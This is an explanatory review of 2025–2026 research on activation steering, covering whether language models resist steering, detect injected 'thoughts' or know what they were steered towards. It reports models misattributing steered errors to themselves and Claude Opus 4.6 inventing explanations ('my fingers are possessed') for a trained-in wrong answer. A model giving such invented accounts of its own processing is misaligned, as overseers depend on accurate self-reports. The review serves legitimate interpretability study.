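A steered model sometimes breaks off partway through an answer and says that it has gone wrong. Golden Gate Claude did this after giving a few false dates and countries, but those replies come from screenshots that users chose to post, and the corrections rarely lasted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) counted how often models do this and tested what triggers it. They use "endogenous steering resistance" for cases in which a model returns to the user's question while the steering is still on.

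### Everyday questions and an unrelated feature

The study asked five models 38 how-to questions, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or change a bike tire. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. Without steering, each model's answers scored between 88 and 92 out of 100 on average.

For each steered trial, the researchers drew a random feature from a sparse autoencoder and added its direction at every token the model wrote. They first excluded the 100 features most active in a normal answer to the question, so that the steering would push the model off the subject. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because a model can more easily recognise a drift towards Hawaiian tourism than one towards diplomatic refusals.

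Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers set the steering strength separately for each one. They aimed for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts, so that the answers would be bad enough to need correcting but still coherent.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then judged the answers. It split an answer wherever the steered model explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The study therefore counts a model as noticing its drift only if it writes that something is wrong, not if it silently returns to the subject. The researchers also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but dropped it because it reported recoveries that a human rater did not find.

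### "Wait, I made a mistake!"

In one trial, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for lists of human body positions. The model first said that the method depends on "the position of the body". It described one method that involved standing with your feet together, leaning forward with your eyes closed and counting how many times you felt a "zap", and then another for sitting. Then it wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake! These methods are not real", apologised for the confusion, and explained that probability is the branch of mathematics that deals with how likely events are.

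The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second lost marks because the vector was still affecting it. The corrected explanation included Snell's law, a rule about how light bends when it passes from one material to another.

The model blamed itself for the error and did not mention interference or ask why body positions had come up. Its apology is correct about the methods, but any reader who knew some mathematics could have pointed out the same thing.

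### How often models restart

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and restarting improved 3.8% of the 4,877, or about 185 answers. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused the restarts, either directly or through the bad text it produced.

The 7.4% figure is somewhat low as a measure of how often the large model catches an error, because it includes answers that had no error to catch. First attempts averaged 26 out of 100 and tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so perhaps three in ten needed no correction. Among answers that did go wrong, the restart rate would be nearer 10%, which means the model never remarked on the problem in about nine derailed answers in ten.

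Restarts don't depend on the choice of judge or on sparse autoencoders. Four other judge models all ranked Llama 3.3 70B first. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with vectors made from activations on random Wikipedia article titles, 3.6% of 278 answers contained a successful restart, almost the same rate as before.

The gap between the models is harder to interpret, because the researchers cannot say whether it comes from size, architecture or training. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B about 41% of the way through its layers, because self-correction showed up better there, and the others between 48% and 62%. Adding the vector earlier leaves more layers in which the model can respond to it.

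In a separate test of ten steering strengths, successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering gave the model less to correct, and stronger steering caused repetition that it could not recover from. The share of restarts that succeeded was highest, at 83%, at one of the weaker settings. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 answers, and the highest restart rate, 2.7%, is only about six answers.

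### The same opening without steering

A model's input includes everything it has written so far in its answer, so an answer about zaps gives it plenty of evidence that something is wrong. To test whether that evidence is enough, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers by the steered Llama 3.3 70B and prefilled them into replies by the same model without steering.

| Length of the off-topic opening | Answers | Unsteered model restarted |
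|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

On the same questions, the model under continuous steering restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers. Its restarts improved the answer about half the time, compared with about 95% for the unsteered model.

The steered rate is below the earlier 7.4% because this test used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excludes those where the model corrected itself early. How much more often the unsteered model restarted therefore depends on which steered rate it is compared with. Even compared with 7.4%, it restarted about as often or more often, with no steering vector to detect. So the steered model probably notices its drift mostly by inferring it from the text, which doesn't meet Lindsey's requirement that a self-report reach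 the model's words by an internal route.

The control does not rule out a small contribution from an internal sign of interference. Steering could produce such a sign and also make it harder for the model to act on that sign. To isolate it, researchers have to ask the model about steering before it has written anything off topic, which this experiment could not do.

### Staying on topic after the restart

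A corrected answer might stay on topic simply because the recent text is on topic. Once the model has written that probability is a branch of mathematics, that sentence makes more mathematics likely, just as one mention of the bridge made another more likely in Golden Gate Claude. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 restarts. They scored only the text that followed, using a simpler relevance scale, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

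| What came before the scored text, with steering on | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage by the unsteered model, as long as the corrected part | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised relevance by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. Recent text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The researchers offer three explanations for the rest. A sentence that rejects the earlier content may guide the model more strongly than a neutral passage on the right subject. Restarting may engage other processes in the model. The model may also use the vector itself as a clue to what it should suppress.

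Another possible explanation is selection bias. The study counts a restart as resistance only if it improved the answer, so the last row contains text that had already turned out well, while the middle row contains whatever the model wrote. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if the two kinds of opening were equally helpful. Regenerating the text many times from each restart, with the steering on, would remove this bias.

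### Twenty-six features

The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They took the unsteered answers to the 38 questions, shuffled them so that each question had the wrong answer, and searched for features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26. Some have labels that sound relevant, such as markers of hesitation, and others concern document formatting.

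Holding all 26 features at zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were no worse. Removing random features with similar activity left both rates slightly higher, so the drop is specific to the chosen set. But three quarters of the restarts remained, so they must depend mostly on something outside that set.

An early version of the paper called these features "off-topic detectors", but the later version drops the name. About half of the 26 are not clearly more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and some are less active. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 reduced successful restarts from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, a difference too small to be conclusive. Removing only the 18 features with higher average activity on mismatched answers, or only the other 8, appeared to work slightly better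 than removing all 26, which is odd if the features form a single detector.

The activity of these features during an answer doesn't settle the matter either. Across 146 successful restarts, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that never went wrong, and stayed at about twice the normal level after the correction. Their activity began to change before the words "wait" or "mistake" appeared, but by then the model had already written a good deal of off-topic text, and the features may have been responding to that.

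### A reminder and a training run

The researchers made restarts much more common by adding one sentence that told the model to stop and "force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved 14.8% of all answers. About half of the restarts succeeded, roughly the same share as without the instruction.

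Two other versions of the added sentence named the cause. One told the model that it was being distracted and gave the feature's label, and the other told it that a feature with that label was steering it. Both said to ignore the influence. They helped, but less than the general instruction to watch for drift. The comparison favours the general instruction, however, because that instruction practically asks for a restart and the judge counts only explicit restarts. The judge would not count a model that heeded the warning and kept to the subject from the start.

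Training produced a similar split between restarting an answer and improving it. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that drifted to subjects such as Roman aqueducts, admitted it and then answered properly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of these and ordinary answers, training it only on the text from the admission onwards so that it would not learn to drift. Successful restarts rose from 0.4% of answers to 18.3%, far above the rate for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat however many self-correction examples the mixture contained, as the vector continued to spoil second attempts.

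The researchers caution that they tried only one training recipe and never trained the model with steering switched on. Doing so might have taught it to correct itself better. As it stands, the result shows that models are easy to teach to admit errors, and that such an admission is weak evidence of any special monitoring inside the model.

### Saying it is wrong, naming the cause, stopping

A language model can notice a slip, say what went wrong, or avoid it the next time without being able to do the other two. A person who notices a slip can usually do all three.

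| Case | Says something is wrong | Names the cause | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude in the bridge-avoidance game | Yes, once the user points it out | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B steered towards body positions | Yes, unprompted | No, calls it a mistake | Mostly |
| Models trained to report steering | Yes, when asked | Often names the concept | No better than before training |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a geometry problem, unsteered | Yes, repeatedly | No, blames possession | No, the final answer is still wrong |

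The third row comes from *Steering Awareness*, which trained models to report an added vector and name its concept. The best model reported the vector in 95.5% of trials and never reported one without steering. The researchers then tested five of the trained models on 150 trivia questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that wrong answer more often than before the training. The rate rose from 14% to 40% in Gemma 2 9B, and from 24% to 29% in Qwen 2.5 7B, the least affected model.

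The experiment shows that training a model to report steering doesn't teach it to withstand steering. The researchers suggest that the signal behind the report never feeds back into the computation that picks the answer. The experiment doesn't show that awareness of steering weakens a model. At high strengths the untrained models often wrote gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent and wrong. The training also did general damage. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B went from obeying 1% of harmful requests to 23% without any steering. The trivia test scored only answers, not reports, so the models may not have detected the steering on every trial they got wrong.

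The geometry problem involves no steering, but the cause of the error is known almost as well as in the steering experiments. Anthropic describes the case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's capabilities and risks. During training, the model worked out several times that the area of a triangle was 24 and each time wrote 48. It first said that it kept writing 48 "by accident", then that a demon had possessed it, and finally that "my fingers are possessed". It then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer. Training had wrongly rewarded the answer 48 for this problem, and Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature for saying that number, which was already active while the model read the question. The model calculated the area correctly and was right that it kept writing the wrong number, but its explanation was a joke or an invention.

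Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and found it again in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts. The model usually recovered, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic had previously blamed wrongly marked answers, but the problem also occurred with variable names in code, so it now attributes the thrashing more broadly to memorised sequences.

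Even when a model offers a cause for steered behaviour, it may blame its own character. When Claude 3 Sonnet condemned the slurs that a clamped feature had made it write, it added "I am clearly biased". The clamp had caused the bias in those replies, so the model was taking responsibility for something the researchers had done, as Llama did when it said "I made a mistake".

### What "compulsive" gets right and wrong

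People describe this behaviour in clinical terms. UCSF NeuroAI Lab called Golden Gate Claude "obsessive", and one of its users compared it to an addict. These terms fit the model's output, in which it keeps returning to a subject against its stated intention, admits this, promises to stop and then does it again. "Compulsive" describes the behaviour better than "confused", because the model can often identify exactly which words it should not have written.

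Unlike a human compulsion, in which an urge typically builds up and eases somewhat when the person gives in, a fixed steering vector stays the same whether the model avoids the topic or mentions it. If anything, each mention makes the next more likely. The vector also comes from outside the model and doesn't change its weights, so the fixation ends when the researcher removes it. Answer thrashing is closer to a human habit in this respect, because training put the wrong number into the model's weights.

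"Compulsive" also suggests distress, and there is some evidence on this from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic averaged activations over 40 cases of thrashing and found that representations of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong answer and fell back when the model recovered. So related activations accompanied the angry language. But a model also needs such representations to write about an angry character, so they don't establish that it felt anything. The recordings also come from unsteered models, and activations during a steered fixation may be different.

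The clinical words are most misleading when applied to the model's admissions. If "I cannot resist" came from a struggle against the vector, it should depend on the vector being there. In the prefill control, however, Llama 3.3 70B wrote "wait, that's not right" with no steering at all, about passages it had not written in that conversation. It had no urge to report. It was correcting bad text about probability that appeared under its own name, as a conscientious assistant would.

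## Can a model tell that it is being steered before its words show it?

Llama 3.3 70B probably corrected its off-topic answers mostly by reading them. In the "injected thoughts" experiment, the main test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asks a model about steering before it has written any odd text that could reveal the steering. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about one time in five. Sceptics have since argued over what made them answer "yes".

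### The prompt and the rule for success

In the first message, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. Lindsey wrote the model's reply, "Ok", in advance. The user then announces trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey computed concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy and bread. On a steered trial, Lindsey added one vector to the residual stream at one layer, from the blank line before "Trial 1" through the end of the model's reply. Each combination of model, layer and steering strength had 50 trials.

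Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to notice an injected thought before or while naming it. A reply that opened with the concept word failed. So did one that denied any injected thought, mentioned the word and then claimed to notice one, because by then the model could have been inferring the injection from what it had already written.

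The judge's instructions are looser in one case: they also allow "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. Because the claim and the name come together, a vector that only made the word more likely could supply the ending, much as stimulated neurons could complete "I am thinking about" with "love". A success of this kind is weaker evidence than a plain "yes" followed by the name.

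| Injected word | What Claude wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Constellations | Yes, it detected a thought, about Orion and the Big Dipper | Success |
| Ocean | It detected nothing, and "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed" | Failure, though the word shows the vector at work |
| Amphitheaters | It detected nothing and felt like its "typical amphitheaters", then called this odd and said yes | Failure, because the word came first |
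| Vegetables | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | Failure, because the concept has taken over |

### One success in five

Opus 4.1 was best at detecting the steering when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4. When the steering was weaker, the model usually denied noticing anything. At high strengths the concept overwhelmed the model, which then wrote about the concept, lost its sense of being an assistant or produced garbled text. Golden Gate Claude's claim to be a bridge looks like this kind of failure. The two studies measure strength differently, but a clamp strong enough to change what a model says it is may already be too strong for the model to report the steering.

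Without steering, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to customers) claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A model that made false claims more than about 3% of the time would be unlikely to make none in 100 trials, so 10 successes in 50 are not lucky guesses. The 20% success rate is a little uncertain because, as with the planted words, Lindsey reported the best of many settings, each tested on 50 trials.

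Lindsey considered that a vector for "dust" might push the model towards any reply that lets it mention dust, and that claiming to have detected a thought about dust might be the easiest such reply. He therefore tried a variant of the prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention dust without claiming to have detected a thought, but it still reported the injection on 18% of 50 trials, which is some evidence against this explanation.

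Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with the names of countries, famous people or objects. Lindsey suggests that the detector, if there is one, may respond only to certain directions.

### How the model behind the bridge demo scored

On the same test, Claude 3 Sonnet made no false claims in the 100 unsteered trials, but it reported injections less often than Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey plots Sonnet's score in a chart of all nine production models but doesn't give the number in the text.

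Some of the older models may have scored badly because they were reluctant to take part. Several of Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which it trained to avoid refusals, did better than the production versions. Lindsey lists the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 as making clearly more correct reports than false claims. The list does not include the variant of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the study gives no reason to think that refusal training was hiding an ability in that model.

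Even the best models missed four in five injections when tested at the best layer and strength, after the experiment had been explained to them. So if a user had asked Golden Gate Claude whether anything was altering its processing, it would most likely have denied it or mentioned the bridge.

The base models, which have had no post-training, claimed to detect thoughts fairly often when there were none. None scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted these false positives from the correct reports. This measure is strict because it subtracts every false claim but credits only claims that named the right concept, so a base model that could sense steering but not name the concept would still fail. Some helpful-only variants also made many false claims, and the variant of Opus 4 most often reported thoughts of "apple" and "elephant". Post-training thus changes how readily a model claims to detect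 something. Lindsey infers that it is also important for the ability itself, but notes that the models also differ in their earlier training.

### "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

The standard prompt tells the model that steering exists, that it may be happening now and what to call it. A model steered in ordinary use would not get this explanation, and nobody told Golden Gate Claude's users to provide it. Lindsey came closest to ordinary use by asking Opus 4.1 a single question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

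The model said yes in 10 of 50 replies without steering, and in 21 of 50 with a concept vector added at strength 2 in the best layer. Because it sometimes said yes without steering, a yes to this question is weak evidence. Only 2 of the 50 steered replies suggested any awareness of the injection.

One of the two came from the vector for "amphitheaters". The model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing", like concert halls made of thought. The other came from the vector for "memories", and the model said something was happening with memory, "like different textures of remembering". Neither reply mentioned an outside influence. The second is particularly weak evidence, because memory is an obvious subject for an AI system to bring up when asked about its experience. The amphitheater reply is harder to explain that way, but a model steered towards amphitheaters may describe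 anything in terms of them, including its own processing.

Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt strengthens the model's ability to detect steering, and that a weaker ability may exist without it. Another possibility is that the explanation gives the model an answer, since a model that has read that researchers inject thoughts about specific words can describe any slight oddity as an injected thought. When asked the open question, it has to come up with the idea of steering itself.

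Lindsey also steered models while asking "What's going on in your mind right now?" Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept more often than the other models did. But a model can name the concept because the vector has made the word likely, without noticing that the thought was out of place.

### Does steering only weaken a "no"?

Steering might make a model say "yes" to any question, including one about steering. To check, Lindsey steered Opus 4.1 with the same vectors while it answered 20 questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about the world, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rest were about the model and included "Do you have a physical form?", which Golden Gate Claude had answered by claiming to be the bridge. Steering didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often.

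The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can hide the effect of steering. If a model gives "yes" a tiny probability when asked whether the Earth is flat, steering may raise that probability a lot without the model ever answering "yes". The post therefore measures the log odds of "yes" against "no" at the first word of the reply. It hypothesizes that steering disturbs the model and shrinks these log odds towards zero, where the two answers are equally likely.

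An invented example shows how this could produce Lindsey's result. Suppose steering cuts the log odds on every question to a third.

| Question | Log odds of "yes", unsteered | Steered | Chance of "yes", unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −15 | −5 | 0.00003% | 0.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1% | 18% |

Counting only the answers would suggest that steering affected just the question about injected thoughts, but the log odds on the flat Earth question moved more than three times as far. After the model says "yes", the vector is still active and makes the injected word a likely next answer, which the post calls "concept leakage". Lindsey also thinks the naming needs little explanation, because steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway, so the disagreement is about how to explain the "yes".

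The post reports tests of 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. Each model's score was how far steering moved its answers to the detection question towards "yes", minus the movement on factual questions. A model that detected steering should score well above zero. The average was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual scores ranged from 4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

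This average is weaker evidence against introspection than it seems. In the invented example, the score is 3 − 10 = −7 because the factual question started with a much firmer "no". If shrinkage works as the post proposes, the score is biased against any detection question on which the model starts less certain, and a real signal of a point or two could disappear. An average over 14 models also cannot rule out that some of them have the ability. However, one of the smallest models has the highest score, and the large negative scores are as hard to explain by introspection as the large positive ones. The wording of the questions may affect the scores more than any introspective ability does.

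The post then reversed the questions. Under steering, the correct answer to "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" is "no", so a general push towards "yes" would move models towards the wrong answer. Shrinkage would move them towards "no" on any question that they answer with a firm "yes" when unsteered, such as whether the Earth is round. Steering moved several models towards "no" on such factual questions, but the results for individual models were mixed. Qwen 14B became more likely to say that a steered trial was a control trial. Mistral 123B moved towards "no" on the detection question and towards "yes" on the factual ones, as a model that noticed steering might. Across all the questions, sorted by their unsteered log odds, most of the movement was towards zero.

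The post also tested injecting one concept and asking about another, for example by adding the vector for "masquerades" and asking whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched. This counts against the claim that these models read the content of the injected thought. They might still have noticed that something had changed without knowing what, but that would need separate evidence.

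### Replies to the objection

Shrinkage can turn a firm "no" into at most an even chance of "yes", so it cannot explain a model that says "yes" on most steered trials. Models trained to report steering say "yes" on far more than half of those trials. Untrained models rarely come close to half, and shrinkage could explain a success rate of 20%.

Random vectors prompted reports from Opus 4.1 less readily than concept vectors did. Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. If any disturbance were enough, random vectors should have worked as well as concept vectors, so this result favours some sensitivity to meaningful directions. It is not decisive, because the later layers may respond more strongly to a direction they use in ordinary text. A concept vector would then also disturb the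 model more than a random vector of the same length.

In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the rate at which the model reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 without the explanation. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits. If steering only disturbed the model in a way that didn't depend on the concept, the answers would carry no information about it, so disturbance cannot fully explain the answers in this model. The low false positive rate is weaker evidence against the disturbance objection, because it comes from trials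 without steering, and the objection is that steering itself could turn a "no" into a "yes".

### Which sentence was altered?

A better reply is to replace yes-or-no questions with a localisation test. The researcher shows the model several numbered sentences, adds a vector to the tokens of one of them and asks which one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to introspect, credits the design to Godet and lists what it controls for. The text is the same wherever the vector is added, so the model can't work out the answer from the words. Testing the vector in every position cancels any preference for the first or last sentence. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model choose sentence 4 over sentence 7.

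*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of question in Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the model's apparent success at yes-or-no detection came entirely from a general shift in its scores. But when asked which of ten sentences had been altered, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) extended the test to three models and checked for three shortcuts they could have used. Accuracy stayed above chance when the labels on the ten positions were shuffled, so the models weren't relying on a fixed link between label and position. Accuracy was low when a word in the text was replaced with the concept's name and no steering was applied. It was below chance with random vectors of the same length, which suggests that the size of the disturbance was not enough for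 the models to succeed. However, the study kept only the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round, so its accuracy figures apply to favourable cases.

Because the visible text is identical in every condition, localisation shows that the model's answer depends on its internal state by a route outside that text. This meets Lindsey's conditions of grounding and internality, but leaves open how much self-knowledge localisation requires.

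Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, argue that detecting steering may require very little. They used OLMo 3, whose developers have published its weights at many stages of training. They gave the model nine numbered sentences and added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of them at layer 0, the first layer. They compared the model's answer about which sentence had been altered with that of a probe, which was trained on a few hundred labelled examples to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

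| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1%, the rate of guessing |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A simple classifier, or probe, could extract the information long before the model could report it. Even before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In another test, three untrained networks received a stronger vector and no question, and a probe could still find the sentence in 31.5% of cases just after the list and in 21.5% after 256 more tokens. Attention mixes earlier tokens into later ones even in an untrained network, so a large enough disturbance leaves a trace in the tokens that follow.

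A model that locates an injection may therefore have learned only to detect a trace that its architecture leaves. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as their probe, and they say their results don't rule out introspection. But they show that success on this test is poor evidence that a model could explain its reasoning or inspect other parts of its processing.

The result also depends heavily on the layer where the vector is injected. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Half of their vectors were random, so even if the model located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones to average 89.6%. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by contrast, random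 vectors did not work. The most likely reason is that Rubin and colleagues used a very large disturbance at the start of the network, so the two studies may have measured different abilities.

Either ability would not necessarily help a model with a steered fixation. In a localisation test, the altered sentence stands out against eight or nine unaltered ones. Lindsey's main prompt also includes unaltered text, since the vector starts only at "Trial 1". In Anthropic's research paper, the clamp on the bridge feature acted on every token from the start. A model steered this way has no unaltered text for comparison, so a mechanism that relies on contrast may fail. Researchers could test this by starting Lindsey's injection at the first token of the conversation and checking whether the success rate falls.

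### Where the dispute stands

The most thorough sceptical review so far is Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), published on 4 December by Eleos AI, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems. Shiller, who is thanked in Lindsey's study for inspiring one of its controls, reran a year's worth of concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection, and how the models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers. Shiller concludes that the evidence is "fairly messy" and that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection.

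That verdict rests partly on Shiller's stated assumption that nobody should presume training is likely to produce introspection. A base model learns to predict text that other people wrote, and it is hard to see why inspecting its own activations would help with that. Lindsey adds that models aren't exposed to concept injection in training, so any detector must have developed for some other purpose. One candidate is a mechanism that reacts to activations that are unusual for the context, which could be useful for ordinary reading. A reader who finds this plausible will need less evidence of introspection than Shiller does. But such a mechanism may represent the oddity as something in the text, or in the character who is speaking, rather than as a fact about the model.

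*emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* varied the steering strength and layer in one of the largest open models and found no reply that met Lindsey's strict rule. The post also cites Morris and Plunkett, who argue that most tests of introspection cannot exclude "causal bypassing", in which an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the state being reported. They consider Lindsey's design the best at excluding it. The null result is therefore evidence against the ability in Llama, but it leaves open what Claude Opus was doing.

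Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers who can steer Claude, because outsiders can't. Lindsey's published controls count how often Opus 4.1 says "yes", and the entropy objection is that these counts can miss a large change in the model's confidence. Anthropic could answer this objection by measuring how steering changes the log odds of "yes" on the detection question and on unrelated questions to which the unsteered model gives an equally weak "no". If the log odds changed much more on the detection question, disturbance alone would no longer explain the 20% detection rate. If they changed equally on all the questions, the model's "yes" would be a general effect of steering rather than a report that it had detected steering.

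## Does a model that notices steering know what it was steered towards?

Under Lindsey's rule, a model fails if it correctly reports an injected thought but names the wrong concept, just as it fails if it reports nothing. These partly correct replies matter because they show what a model says when it has noticed an injected thought but has to guess the concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored whether a model notices steering separately from whether it can name the concept. They gave Lindsey's prompt to two of the largest open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and used 821 concepts, made up of Lindsey's 50 words and 771 common nouns. Claude 3 Haiku graded about 88,000 steered trials across the layers and steering strengths they analysed. The percentages exclude garbled and off-topic replies.

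| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Correct naming at the worst layer | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| False positives without steering | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

There are too few unsteered runs to rule out a false positive rate of several per cent, but such a rate would not explain detection rates this high. Qwen noticed the vector most often at layer 30 and named it most often at layer 70, which suggests that the two abilities do not depend on the same processing.

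These figures also help explain a failed replication on the same Llama model. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", mainly at layer 84, and found no reply in 400 that both detected and named the concept. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found correct naming in only 0.7% of usable replies, so 400 trials would produce about three successes at most. In the failed replication, Llama reliably named the concept only at strengths that turned its text into nonsense.

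### Three wrong guesses in four were "apple"

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came next, with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

If a model could detect even a little of the vector's content, its wrong guesses should be related to the right concept, such as "mountain" or "fire" for volcanoes. A model that answers "apple" whether the vector stands for volcanoes, secrecy or trumpets gives no information about the vector. With the "apple" answers excluded, Qwen's remaining 918 guesses still favoured pleasant things that are easy to picture. They averaged 4.06 out of 5 on a standard concreteness scale, against 3.70 for the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is, and answer with a stock word.

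The grading weakens this argument somewhat. Haiku was instructed to accept related answers as correct, such as "weather" for lightning, so only unrelated guesses counted as wrong. The better evidence is that exact answers and near misses together did not exceed 14% at any layer, while Qwen claimed to detect something in up to 54% of replies.

It is only partly clear why the most common wrong guess is "apple". Asked to "Name a word", unsteered Qwen answers "apple" with a probability of 97%, so a habit of giving that answer can account for much of its behaviour. This can't explain Llama's guesses, because unsteered Llama answers "apple" with a probability of only 0.01% and its most likely answer is "cloud". When steered, Llama still guesses "apple" more than any other wrong concept.

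### A hint, an early stop and a word count

In their second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the "Ok" that Lindsey had prefilled in the model's first reply with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have answered the researcher's introduction with, for example, "Bread." Without steering, neither model took this odd reply as a sign of tampering. With steering, the prefilled word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the steering, at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

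The experiment shows that a model can get better at naming the concept without getting similarly better at detecting the steering, and that it can pick up the name from the text. The result doesn't rule out that the model had some sense of the concept before the hint, because printing the answer in the conversation would also help a model that had a faint sense of it.

The third experiment, on Qwen alone, stopped the steering at the end of the user's question. Detection hardly changed, so Qwen did not need the vector during its answer to detect the steering. But it named the right concept much less often when the vector had been added at layer 50 or later. Most of the correct naming at those layers had therefore come from the vector pushing Qwen towards the word as it answered. At layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no reliable difference to naming, but Qwen also guessed "apple" most at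 these layers.

The last experiment measured how far into the reply the guess appeared. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct names took about 15 words when the vector was added at layer 20 and about 43 when it was added at layer 35. "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about apple" is 11 words long, so the wrong guesses came about as early as a full reply allows. By the time a model names the right word after 43 words, the vector has acted on it through several more phrases. This fits the idea that the vector gradually overcame the default guess, though a model that needed time to work out a faint signal would also take longer.

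### Another model, a pair of hands and a cow

These experiments count "yes, I detect an injected thought" as a real detection. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with a similar question that should get a "no". They showed the steered model a transcript of a researcher questioning a different AI model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered model said yes about the other model as often as it did about itself. The transcript held no evidence either way, so at those layers steering probably just made the model more likely to answer "yes" to this kind of question.

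The later experiments therefore concentrated on layers where the models said yes mainly about themselves, but even there Qwen sometimes said yes to control questions. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it said that it could feel its hands in 29% of replies, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind in 16.3%. Both rates were lower than the rate for its own injected thoughts, so the general tendency to agree does not explain all of the detection. The unexplained part is much smaller than the headline rate of 53.9%.

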